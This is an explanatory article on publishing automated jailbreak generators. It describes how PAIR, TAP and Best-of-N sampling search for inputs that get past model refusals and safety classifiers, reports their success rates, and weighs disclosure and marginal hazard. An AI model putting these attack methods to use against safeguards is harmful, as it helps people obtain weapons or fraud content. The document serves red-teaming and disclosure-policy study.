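# Publishing Automated Jailbreak Generators: PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N Sampling and Later Cases

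## What a jailbreak generator is and the forms in which one can be published

A jailbreak generator is a program that automatically searches for inputs that get an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a phishing email or help with a weapon. Many companies that offer chatbots also add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. Both safeguards can fail. By early 2023 users were trading wordings that got past the refusals, and later that year researchers began to publish programs that find such wordings without human involvement. Researchers publish this work mainly because developers need hard tests of their safeguards, but it also reaches people who want the harmful output. How much it helps those people presumably depends on whether it contains only a description or a program that is ready to run, though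 people disagree about how much this difference matters.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards exist to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the word in much the same way in its classification of attacks on machine learning. The model under attack is the target model, each message to it is a query, and the query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may use. A black-box attack needs only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. A white-box attack needs the model's internals, so an attacker can run it directly only on a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) they have.

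Many generators also use language models on the attacking side. NIST describes a loop in which an attacker model writes a candidate jailbreak, the target responds, and a judge, which may be a model or a simple rule, decides whether the response counts as a success. If it doesn't, the attacker model revises the candidate and tries again until something works or the budget runs out. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an early and much-copied example. Other generators have no attacker model. GCG, a white-box method from 2023, uses the target's internals to optimise a string of characters that it appends to the request.

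### A prompt, a technique and a program

A single working prompt is text that anyone can paste into a chat window, including the developer, who can then block it. A role-play template called AIM was popular in 2023. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench*. It worked for 90% of them on Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, and for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers think OpenAI had probably patched the template because so many people were using it.

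A described technique is an idea for making prompts, such as using role-play or translating a request into a less common language. An idea is harder to block than a particular prompt, but the reader still has to write the prompts, see which ones fail and try again.

Developers can block the prompts a generator finds, but its user can then run the program again to look for new ones. On the same 100 requests, PAIR, which writes new prompts for each request and each target, succeeded on 71% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4, the two models on which AIM had failed completely. This suggests that a generator can remain useful after its earlier prompts are blocked, but nobody tested this directly by running PAIR, patched what it found and running it again. A generator also keeps working only if a fix leaves other jailbreaks that it can find. In their original PAIR experiments, Chao and colleagues had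 success rates of 4% or less on Llama 2 and two Claude models, which they attributed to more extensive safety training. A defence that covers a whole family of disguises could make both the program and its existing prompts ineffective.

### How to read an attack success rate

Researchers report how well an attack works as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a response that the judge counts as harmful within a stated number of attempts. Suppose a researcher tests a generator on 100 harmful requests, with up to 20 queries for each, and the judge finds a harmful response for 35 of the requests. The ASR is 35%. If the successes took eight queries each on average, the generator sent 35 × 8 + 65 × 20 = 1,580 messages, of which about 2% worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*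 that the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the number is usually the share of goals that the attacker reached.

A bigger budget raises the attack success rate (ASR) even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Real attacks are adjusted after failures, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is only a guide. Still, the effect has misled people. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. The first method had, in effect, counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG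 had been allowed one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from a large survey of jailbreak methods to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got an ASR of 83%. The best jailbreak in the survey had scored 88% on that model, but with a different judge, so the comparison is rough.

The judge matters at least as much. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them real jailbreaks, and checked six candidate judges against the majority vote. The first three columns of figures below are their results. The last column, calculated from those results, shows the ASR each judge would give on average for an attack that truly succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, with one response per request. The formula, from Chouldechova and colleagues, multiplies the true success rate by the share of jailbreaks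 the judge catches, then adds the share of requests on which the attack fails multiplied by the judge's false positive rate.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | ASR reported when the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 47% |
| Classifier from a 2023 red-teaming contest | 81% | 11% | 30% | 35% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% | 47% |
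| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned BERT model | 66% | 4% | 74% | 13% |

So the same attack could have a measured success rate anywhere from 13% to 47%. Overall agreement with the experts is a poor guide to how much the rate is distorted. The contest classifier and the list of refusal phrases agree with the experts about equally often, yet using them would give rates 12 points apart. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open model that other researchers can rerun, because they cared most about not calling harmless responses jailbreaks, but it missed almost half of the real ones.

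A judge's error rates also depend on the material it judges. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 300 pairs, including 100 harmless exchanges that look a little like harmful ones, and the false positive rate of the refusal-phrase list rose from 23% to 64%. They switched to Llama-3-70B as the judge. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was then 34%, down from 48% in the original paper, and its rate on GPT-3.5 was 71%, up from 51%. The requests, model versions and query budget were the same. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since these were separate runs of a randomised search, but shifts in opposite directions on two models are hard to correct for afterwards.

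Nguyen and colleagues found the widest gap when they tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% when success meant a response without refusal phrases, and 2.7% when it meant a specific and convincing answer. They read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids refusal phrases but gives an attacker nothing useful.

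Even a recent and careful benchmark has this problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, checked its judge against human labels. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. The benchmark's overall rate of unsafe responses under attack was 18.65%. That rate would have been higher if the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout, so the error rates measured in the check evidently do not carry over to the main run.

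Test sets differ too, and some contain requests that no sensible developer would refuse, so getting a model to answer them is not a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests in the survey mentioned above and found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

Finally, the success rate may depend on when the target model was released. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates in the original papers, and one reason they give is that the older models may have been easier to break. PAIR's published targets date from 2023 and early 2024, so its percentages are a weak basis for predicting how well the program would work against a model released in late 2026.

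### The forms of publication

An ASR therefore measures, at best, how well an attack works in one laboratory set-up. It doesn't measure how much of the work a reader could have done without the authors' help, which depends on the form in which they publish. The forms below are in rough order of completeness.

1. A general description: the kind of disguise the attack uses and how well it works. The MLCommons benchmark stays close to this level. Maple and colleagues publish attack categories, scoring rules and pooled results, and they withhold the prompts, templates, transformation procedures, code and detailed configurations.
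2. Pseudocode, which sets out the algorithm in a few lines that a programmer can follow but a computer cannot run.
3. Full instructions in an appendix, meaning the actual text that the attacker model and the judge receive. The PAIR paper has both pseudocode and a complete set of instructions.
4. Runnable code, which a user can download, point at a target and start.
5. The successful prompts. JailbreakBench keeps a public archive of them, with the responses they drew and the number of queries each took.
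6. A trained attacker model. Here the skill is in the weights of a model that has learned to write jailbreaks, so there may be no instructions to copy.
7. A hosted service. Somebody else runs the generator, and the customer types in a request.

These forms are ordered by completeness, and a more complete form is not necessarily more hazardous. An archive of successful prompts is easier to use than code, but it becomes outdated sooner. A hosted service is the easiest to use, but its operator can turn customers away, keep logs or shut it down. The publisher of a file can do none of these things once people have downloaded it.

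Authors also choose who gets the material and when. Maple and colleagues reserve their attack materials for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Chao and colleagues sent the JailbreakBench prompts and results to leading AI companies before making them public. This is a step towards coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected developers first and publish after an agreed time or a fix.

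### The question of marginal hazard

The hazard that matters when deciding whether to publish is the marginal hazard, meaning the harm that publication makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. Maple and colleagues apply a test of this kind by asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. For code, the natural baseline is the paper that would have appeared anyway. Code for a very effective attack could therefore have a low marginal hazard if any competent programmer could rebuild it from the paper in an afternoon. The marginal hazard could be high even for a mediocre attack if the paper left out the part that makes it work.

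Two groups have reached opposite policies on this. Chao and colleagues defend their open archive by arguing that the code for most jailbreak attacks is already public, that search engines can supply most of the information the prompts extract, and that developers can train models on the prompts to make them more resistant. The first argument has some force, but it is stronger for later releases than for the first, because earlier releases made much of that code public. Whether the second holds depends on the request. Maple and colleagues gave particular scrutiny to indiscriminate weapons because a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back in that area. They assessed each disclosure by its worst realistic harm because publication cannot be undone.

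Forms of publication could differ in how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to use them, and in how long they stay useful after a fix. Pseudocode is of little use to someone who cannot program. A skilled attacker may be able to rebuild a generator but still prefer to download one, and a published attacker model that is already trained may spare readers computing costs that few could pay. After a fix, a generator may stay useful longer than the prompts it has produced.

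Publishing code or prompts can help defenders, because other researchers need them to check a result and developers need them to test a repair. But when a benchmark's prompts are public, developers can also train their models on those particular prompts, which would raise scores without making the models any harder to break. Maple and colleagues give this as a second reason for withholding their prompts.

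## PAIR and TAP: attacker-model pipelines released with their code

PAIR and TAP were both released almost in full, with the algorithm, the complete instructions for the attacker model and working code. A group at the University of Pennsylvania published PAIR in October 2023. Researchers at Yale and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, published TAP, an extension of PAIR, that December. Because both papers are so detailed, they are useful for examining how much the code added. They are also relevant to a common defence of such releases, that attack code is public anyway, because the PAIR team later made that argument.

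### How PAIR works

PAIR runs the loop of attacker model, target and judge described earlier. After each failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score. It keeps the whole history of its attempts and writes a short note on what to improve before writing the next prompt. The target receives only the current prompt, so each attempt starts a new conversation.

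The program runs many of these exchanges, called streams, in parallel. The July 2024 version of the paper uses 30 streams of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request.

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, but the refinement seems to matter less than the name suggests. Chao and colleagues found that the attack was most likely to succeed in the first or second round and that further rounds added less and less. Much of the method's strength must then come from its many fresh starts and from the attacker model's instructions, which are all a first attempt has to go on. The researchers describe the wording of those instructions as crucial, and they tested parts of it. On Vicuna, the success rate fell from 93% to 76% when they removed the worked examples, and to 87% when they removed the notes on what to improve. A reader with only the pseudocode would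 therefore have lacked something useful, but the version without examples still worked on most requests, though against a target with weak safety training.

### PAIR's results

The July 2024 version jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. The rate was 4% for Llama 2, and 3% and 0% for two Claude models.

With Vicuna as the target, a successful jailbreak using PAIR took 34 seconds on average and cost about $0.03 in fees to model providers, and the program could run on an ordinary computer. GCG, the white-box method, took 1.8 hours and needed a specialised processor with 72 GB of memory. Money and hardware were therefore hardly an obstacle to using PAIR. The remaining obstacles were the skill to run the program and, for some targets, the model's safety training.

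PAIR's GPT-4 figure varies a good deal with the set-up. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) reran PAIR for comparison in *Tree of Attacks*, the paper that introduced TAP, and JailbreakBench has another measurement.

| Where the figure appears | Requests | Attacker model | Judge | PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR paper, October 2023 | 50 from AdvBench | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 62% |
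| TAP paper | The same 50 | Vicuna | GPT-4 | 60% |
| PAIR paper, July 2024 | 100 from JailbreakBench | Mixtral | Llama Guard | 48% |
| JailbreakBench | The same 100 | Mixtral | Llama-3-70B | 34% |

AdvBench is an older collection of 520 harmful requests with many near-duplicates (24 of them ask for bomb instructions), so the Pennsylvania group picked out 50. On those 50, the original result and the rerun differ by a single request. The drop from 60% to 48% is harder to interpret because the requests, the attacker model, the judge and the version of GPT-4 all changed. Between the 48% and 34% results, the main known difference is the judge. Published figures for PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 thus range from about a third to over three fifths.

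### What TAP adds

TAP stands for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. It keeps PAIR's three roles and changes the search, so that attempts form a tree instead of separate chains. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt that survived the last round. This is the branching.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for, before any of them reach the target.
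3. The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers. The program stops if one of them is a jailbreak.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round and drops the rest.

PAIR is the special case with one variation per step and no discarding.

On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the 50 AdvBench requests and PAIR on 60%. The rates were 84% and 44% on GPT-4 Turbo, 94% and 78% on GPT-4o, and 60% and 24% on Claude 3 Opus. Both almost always failed on Llama 2 (4% and 0%). TAP averaged 28.8 queries per request on GPT-4, counting failures. The paper's introduction gives 37.7 for PAIR, but the results table lists that figure for GPT-3.5 and 39.6 for GPT-4.

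These averages don't show that PAIR and TAP had different query limits. PAIR failed on every request to Llama 2 and averaged exactly 60 queries, so 60 was evidently its limit. TAP averaged 116 on Claude 3 Opus, and Mehrotra and colleagues' limits on tree size would allow over 300 for one request. TAP could keep working on a hard request long after PAIR had to stop, which by itself would raise its success rate.

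An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and measure again, suggests that budget isn't the whole explanation. Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP without branching 40 times on each request and counted any success, but its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo still fell from 84% to 48%, close to PAIR's 44%. When TAP didn't discard off-topic prompts, the rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The 12-point drop is only six requests and could be chance, but the increase in queries is too large to be chance. The effect sizes are rough because the test covered only one target model and 50 requests.

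GPT-4, which served as the judge, may also have inflated TAP's scores a little. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it had a false positive rate of 13% and no false negatives. They got similar results when they labelled responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and when they repeated the experiment on 123 new requests.

They then put Llama Guard, a safety classifier, in front of the targets. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests for GPT-4, while PAIR fell to 39%. But Llama Guard was a weak defense. It had missed about half of the real jailbreaks when tested as a judge, so the result is little evidence of how TAP would do against a better classifier.

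### What each team released

| | Attack code | Attacker model's instructions | Successful prompts | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, October 2023 | Public repository | Complete, in an appendix | Examples in the paper | No mention in the main text |
| TAP, December 2023 | Public repository | Complete, in an appendix | A handful | The team reported its findings to the organisations concerned |
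| JailbreakBench, April 2024 | None; a library for testing prompts and defences | None | Archive covering four attacks | The team sent prompts and results to leading AI companies before publication |

The Pennsylvania group said they built PAIR because developers need efficient attacks to test their models before wide use. They also expected the program to help produce training data that would make models safer. The paper's main text doesn't discuss misuse of the program itself, and the only reason it gives for including the code is to let others reproduce the experiments.

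Mehrotra and colleagues discuss the risks in more detail. They acknowledge that TAP lets people obtain harmful content with fewer resources, and argue that open research on such weaknesses is needed to attract attention and funding to fixing them. As mitigating factors, they say that they had reported the findings, that the code takes some technical knowledge to use, and that they were releasing only a few successful prompts.

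Running TAP does require some technical knowledge, but roughly what it takes to install somebody else's Python project. That would have stopped many casual users in 2023, but hardly anyone who writes software. iamgroot42's *TAP* is a copy of the team's repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. According to its README file, which explains how to use the program, the user enters access keys for the model providers and starts a run with one command. The repository also includes a demonstration notebook, "for ease of use", that covers several well-known models.

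Withholding the prompts had some effect, even though the team released the program that generates them. It made almost no difference to anyone who could run the program, but a large archive would have given other people jailbreaks to paste into a chat window. Jailbreaks often work on more than one model. Of 42 that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o and 24 on GPT-4, although only six worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

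Mehrotra and colleagues don't say how long before publication they told the developers, or whether they waited for a response. It isn't clear that there was a fix to wait for. Robust Intelligence wrote in *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), published the same day as the paper, that it saw no obvious patch for the underlying weakness. Coordinated disclosure comes from ordinary software, where a developer can usually repair a particular flaw in weeks or months. Early notice of a method like TAP still gives developers time to train on the prompts it finds, but the problem may never be resolved to the point where publication is safe.

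The same announcement invited readers to get in touch about Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall, a product that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The company therefore stood to gain from publicity about an attack that developers' own safeguards didn't stop. This commercial interest in openness is a reason to be careful with the claim that openness was the best way to get the problem fixed, but not a reason to doubt the measurements, some of which other people could rerun.

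### How close the papers were to code

A generator of this kind consists of the loop, the instructions for the attacker model and the judge, the choice of models and settings, and the code that connects them. The PAIR and TAP papers include the instructions, the names of the models, the settings, and pseudocode for the loop, which is ten lines long for PAIR and about thirty for TAP.

The remaining work is routine programming to call the model providers, extract the new prompt from the attacker model's output, and handle output in the wrong format. Small mistakes can lower the success rate without any obvious sign, but a competent programmer could probably have built a working version of PAIR within a few days in 2023 using only the paper. Software that rebuilds attacks from papers automatically now exists too, and a later section covers it.

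Mehrotra and colleagues say that TAP takes only a few more lines of code than PAIR. PAIR's code was already public, and the TAP team built on it, according to the README in iamgroot42's copy of the repository. The remark therefore shows that the step from one public program to a better one was small. It isn't proof that the paper was as useful as the program, because it leaves out the work of writing PAIR's code in the first place.

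In the same passage they argue that the improvement was far from obvious, because PAIR's designers had tried several ways to strengthen their method and hadn't found this one. If that is right, the hard part of TAP was the idea, which fits in a paragraph and let TAP jailbreak GPT-4 on 15 more of the 50 requests than PAIR did. Withholding the repository would not have protected the idea, because even a fairly general description of the method would have revealed it.

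*Parley* (2023), a minimal version of TAP, provides some evidence of how fast others could follow. The security company Dreadnode created its repository on 18 December 2023, thirteen days after TAP was announced. The developers rewrote and expanded the instructions, simplified the handling of the tree and connected the program to nine models. They therefore took at most thirteen days to start, but the date doesn't show how long they took to finish. The case is also not a clean test of working from prose, because they had the published instructions and may have had the TAP team's code.

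For PAIR and TAP, the important decision was probably to print the attacker model's complete instructions. With those in the appendix, the repository saved readers some days of ordinary work and debugging. This mattered most to people with too little programming skill to do that work themselves, and to researchers who needed to be sure they were running the same attack as everyone else. If the teams had published only the code's general structure, attackers would have had to write and test their own instructions. The PAIR ablation only partly shows how much this would have hindered them, because it removed the examples and left the rest of the instructions in place.

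### Later use

Both programs soon became standard tools for testing language models. The vulnerability scanner garak, an open-source tool that runs known attacks against a language model, includes TAP by calling the code that Robust Intelligence released. PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool for testing AI systems, also has a TAP component, documented in *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*. Microsoft wrote its own implementation, as Dreadnode had done. The release was convenient for defenders, but serious ones could evidently write the code themselves, and serious attackers would be able to as well.

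Mehrotra and colleagues presented TAP in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. By then, the company's researchers listed their affiliation as "Robust Intelligence @ Cisco". PAIR became one of the four attacks in JailbreakBench, and papers on defences still use PAIR as a baseline.

An old attack can give misleading results on a newer model. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tested a defence for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their default target was a small open model, DeepSeek-R1 7B. A safety classifier rated 53% of the model's responses to unaltered JailbreakBench requests as safe, and 68% under PAIR. If the remaining responses count as successes, PAIR succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 47% for the unaltered requests.

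PAIR did change the model's behaviour, cutting the share of responses containing refusal phrases from 52% to 13%. The attacker model most likely softened or blurred the requests while rewriting them, so the target complied more often but with less harmful material. Classifier errors could also explain part of the result. Either way, a generator isn't much use against a target that already answers half of the requests unmodified. With the defence Kim and colleagues propose, the classifier rated 91% of responses under PAIR as safe.

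Figures for PAIR or TAP against the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. The newest commercial targets in the two papers are GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from the first half of 2024. The programs may no longer reach 90% on current models, but they could still be harmful. A user can replace the attacker model with a stronger one without changing the method, and the published results don't show how much that would offset better safety training.

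### The argument that attack code is already public

All six PAIR authors were among the twelve people who wrote JailbreakBench, which published an archive of successful prompts in April 2024. Chao and colleagues acknowledge there that others in the field had hesitated to release such material, but argue mainly that malicious users can already produce the prompts because most attack code is open. This position seems to have lasted, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints the JailbreakBench material with the same case for release. A May 2026 review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, lists JailbreakBench among thirteen collections of requests for malicious code and notes its MIT licence, which lets people reuse and modify the software with few conditions.

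The argument is good for PAIR's own prompts. The generator had been public for six months, and jailbreaking a weak target with it cost a few cents. Anyone who could load the archive, which takes a few lines of Python, could have run the generator almost as easily to get new prompts.

Chao and colleagues also justify the archive by saying that researchers couldn't get hold of such prompts, which seems to contradict their claim that releasing them adds nothing. But an archive can be worth a lot to researchers and little to attackers, because a researcher comparing two defences needs the exact prompts that others used, while an attacker can use any prompt that works.

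JailbreakBench has an example of the benefit. PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests against an undefended GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues then tried the prompts it had found on the same model with several defences. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes copies of a prompt, reduced the success rate to 19%. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety check on the rest, reduced it to 1%. Chao and colleagues point out that this is the easiest kind of test for a defence, because an attacker could adapt to the defence.

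It is less certain how much the field needed the prompts in particular. Chao and colleagues list the papers that used JailbreakBench within two months of its preliminary release. Two used the prompts, one used the judge's instructions, and six used the list of harmful requests. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was another early user. Most of this early benefit would have come without the archive of prompts, although two months is a short period to judge from.

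The argument is weaker for other material in the same archive, which includes prompts from an attack by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion. All three also co-wrote JailbreakBench, and their paper on the attack dates from the same month as the benchmark's. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests for GPT-4 and 90% for Llama 2, compared with 34% and 0% for PAIR. PAIR's code gave nobody a practical way to produce those Llama 2 prompts, so its public release was no reason to think the prompts added nothing. The argument holds only if an attack of similar strength against the same target is already available, which has to be checked for each release.

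It also overlooks people who can't program, who have little use for public code but a lot of use for a prompt they can copy. Chao and colleagues could answer that these people had long been able to find popular jailbreaks on websites. That is partly true, but AIM, the best known of these jailbreaks, no longer worked on either GPT model, and some of the sites had gone offline.

The more general reply is that each release helps justify the next. PAIR's code made TAP easier to write. TAP's publication led to Parley within two weeks, and to components in testing tools. By April 2024 so much code was public that the PAIR researchers could cite this as a reason for releasing prompts. Each step may have added little hazard because the previous one had raised the baseline, but the researchers had raised that baseline themselves. The argument that each release adds little hazard gives them no point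 at which to stop, so it would permit a long series of modest improvements whose total effect nobody would have agreed to at the start.

The strength of this reply depends on the decision in question, and for a single release it changes little. Withholding the archive in April 2024 would not have removed PAIR from anyone's computer, and it would have hurt defenders somewhat. A team has to decide given what is already public, and it would be odd to withhold a harmless file because somebody else published a harmful one.

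The reply is much stronger when the same people make several releases in a row, or when a conference or funder sets a rule for everyone. In October 2023, the Pennsylvania group could foresee that others would build on PAIR, and its likely successors were among the consequences of publishing it. TAP appeared less than two months later. A fair estimate of PAIR's marginal hazard would have included some of TAP's hazard, reduced by the chance that someone would have found the same improvement without PAIR.

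That chance is hard to estimate. Search trees were already familiar in language model research, and the PAIR paper alone, with its pseudocode and instructions, would have been enough to build on. Releasing the repository probably brought TAP forward by days or weeks, while publishing the paper in full may have brought it forward by much more. The "already public" argument is usually about code, but in this case the sequence of releases would have been much the same if PAIR's code had stayed private and the appendix had been published unchanged.

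## Best-of-N sampling: a released method whose success grows with the number of attempts

PAIR and TAP depend on instructions for an attacker model, which the papers could have omitted. Best-of-N sampling has no attacker model, so it has no such instructions to withhold. Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* in December 2024 and released the code. The program makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as capitalizing some letters, and sends the result to the target. A judge checks the response. If it isn't harmful, the program makes different random changes to the original request and tries again, until the judge reports a success or the program has made N attempts.

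Unlike PAIR, Best-of-N sampling does not use failed attempts to improve later ones. A single attempt is therefore unlikely to succeed, and the method relies almost entirely on making many.

### The experiment

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request. They also tested models that accept images or speech, where they randomly changed the look of the image or the sound of the voice and allowed up to 7,200 attempts.

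GPT-4o acted as the judge, and people then read every response it had flagged. This human check was essential because false positives accumulate over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. Over 10,000 attempts, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests.

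The reviewers counted a response as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete, which makes the rates somewhat generous. But the program stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. If a reviewer then overruled the judge, the request usually counted as a failure, although later attempts might have worked. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high numbers of attempts.

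### Results on the models of 2024

| Target | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When the researchers sent each request once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to one of 159 requests (0.6%). With 100 altered attempts per request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. For the Gemini figures, the researchers turned off Google's optional safety filter because an attacker could do the same. The method also succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful output from inside the model.

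Most of the successes cost little. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of the requests. The $9 appears to cover all 159 requests, in which case each success cost about 11 cents.

At 500 attempts on text, the random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times the success rate of resending the same request unaltered, depending on the model. Minimizing the randomness in the target's own responses made less difference, lowering the success rate by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues found no patterns in the successful prompts. The type of change had no clear relation to the content of the request, and when they showed the models lists of prompts that had worked and prompts that had failed, the models identified no difference. The attack seems to exploit chance variation in how a model responds to messy input, rather than one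 particular weakness that a developer could repair.

### Newer models

The method still worked on some models released after the first paper. In the version presented at NeurIPS, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report that it also worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the text form of the method on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. With 1,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 93% of the HarmBench requests according to one automatic judge and 89% according to another. The true rates may be lower, because each additional attempt gives a judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success.

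Developers can also use more computing power for defence. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of attacks succeeded less often when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had more time to reason. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

The closest evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play framings, on Anthropic's models. Franco applied six of them once each to 7,826 requests, for 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The success rate was 0.17% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Claude Fable 5.

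Each request had only six attempts, so these very low figures don't show how the models would do against Best-of-N. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on a single plain request was also below 1%. Franco found that adaptive attacks did better than fixed disguises. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a random search for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The search found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than the single prompt that Best-of-N needs, which only has to work once on one request, so a model for which the search found none could still be vulnerable to Best-of-N. Best-of-N is probably much less effective against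 the best-defended models of 2026 than it was in 2024, but these results give no good estimate of its success rate at 10,000 attempts.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula, a power law, describes most of their results:

−log(ASR) = *a* *N*^(−*b*)

Here ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1, log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. The left-hand side is large when the attack rarely works and falls to zero as the success rate approaches 100%. *b* sets how quickly it falls as the number of attempts grows.

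The constants *a* and *b* can be estimated from the published success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. The value of −log(ASR) falls from 0.892 to 0.248, a factor of 3.6, while the number of attempts grows by a factor of 100. So 100^*b* = 3.6, which gives a *b* of 0.277, and *a* is 0.892 × 3.6, or about 3.2. At 1,000 attempts, the formula gives −log(ASR) = 3.2 × 1,000^(−0.277) = 0.47, which is a success rate of about 62%. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts therefore adds about 21 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 16.

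This agrees well with the measured curve. At about 6,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues report 74% for this model, and the formula gives 75%. At 500 attempts, they report 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o. The formula gives 57% for Claude and, using GPT-4o's 50% and 89% as starting points, 69% for GPT-4o. The two published figures for 500 attempts were very likely swapped.

The researchers also tested whether the law could be used for forecasting by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final success rate, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models on which the attack was most successful by the end, and GPT-4o's success rate grew slightly faster than the law predicted.

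### Why the curve has this shape

A power law is surprising at first, because the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a much faster, exponential decline. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slow growth to differences between requests. Using data from the Best-of-N experiments, they confirmed that the failure rate for each request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate falls more slowly because some requests are far harder than others. Suppose, for example, that a test set has four equally large groups of requests, with these chances of success per attempt:

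| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
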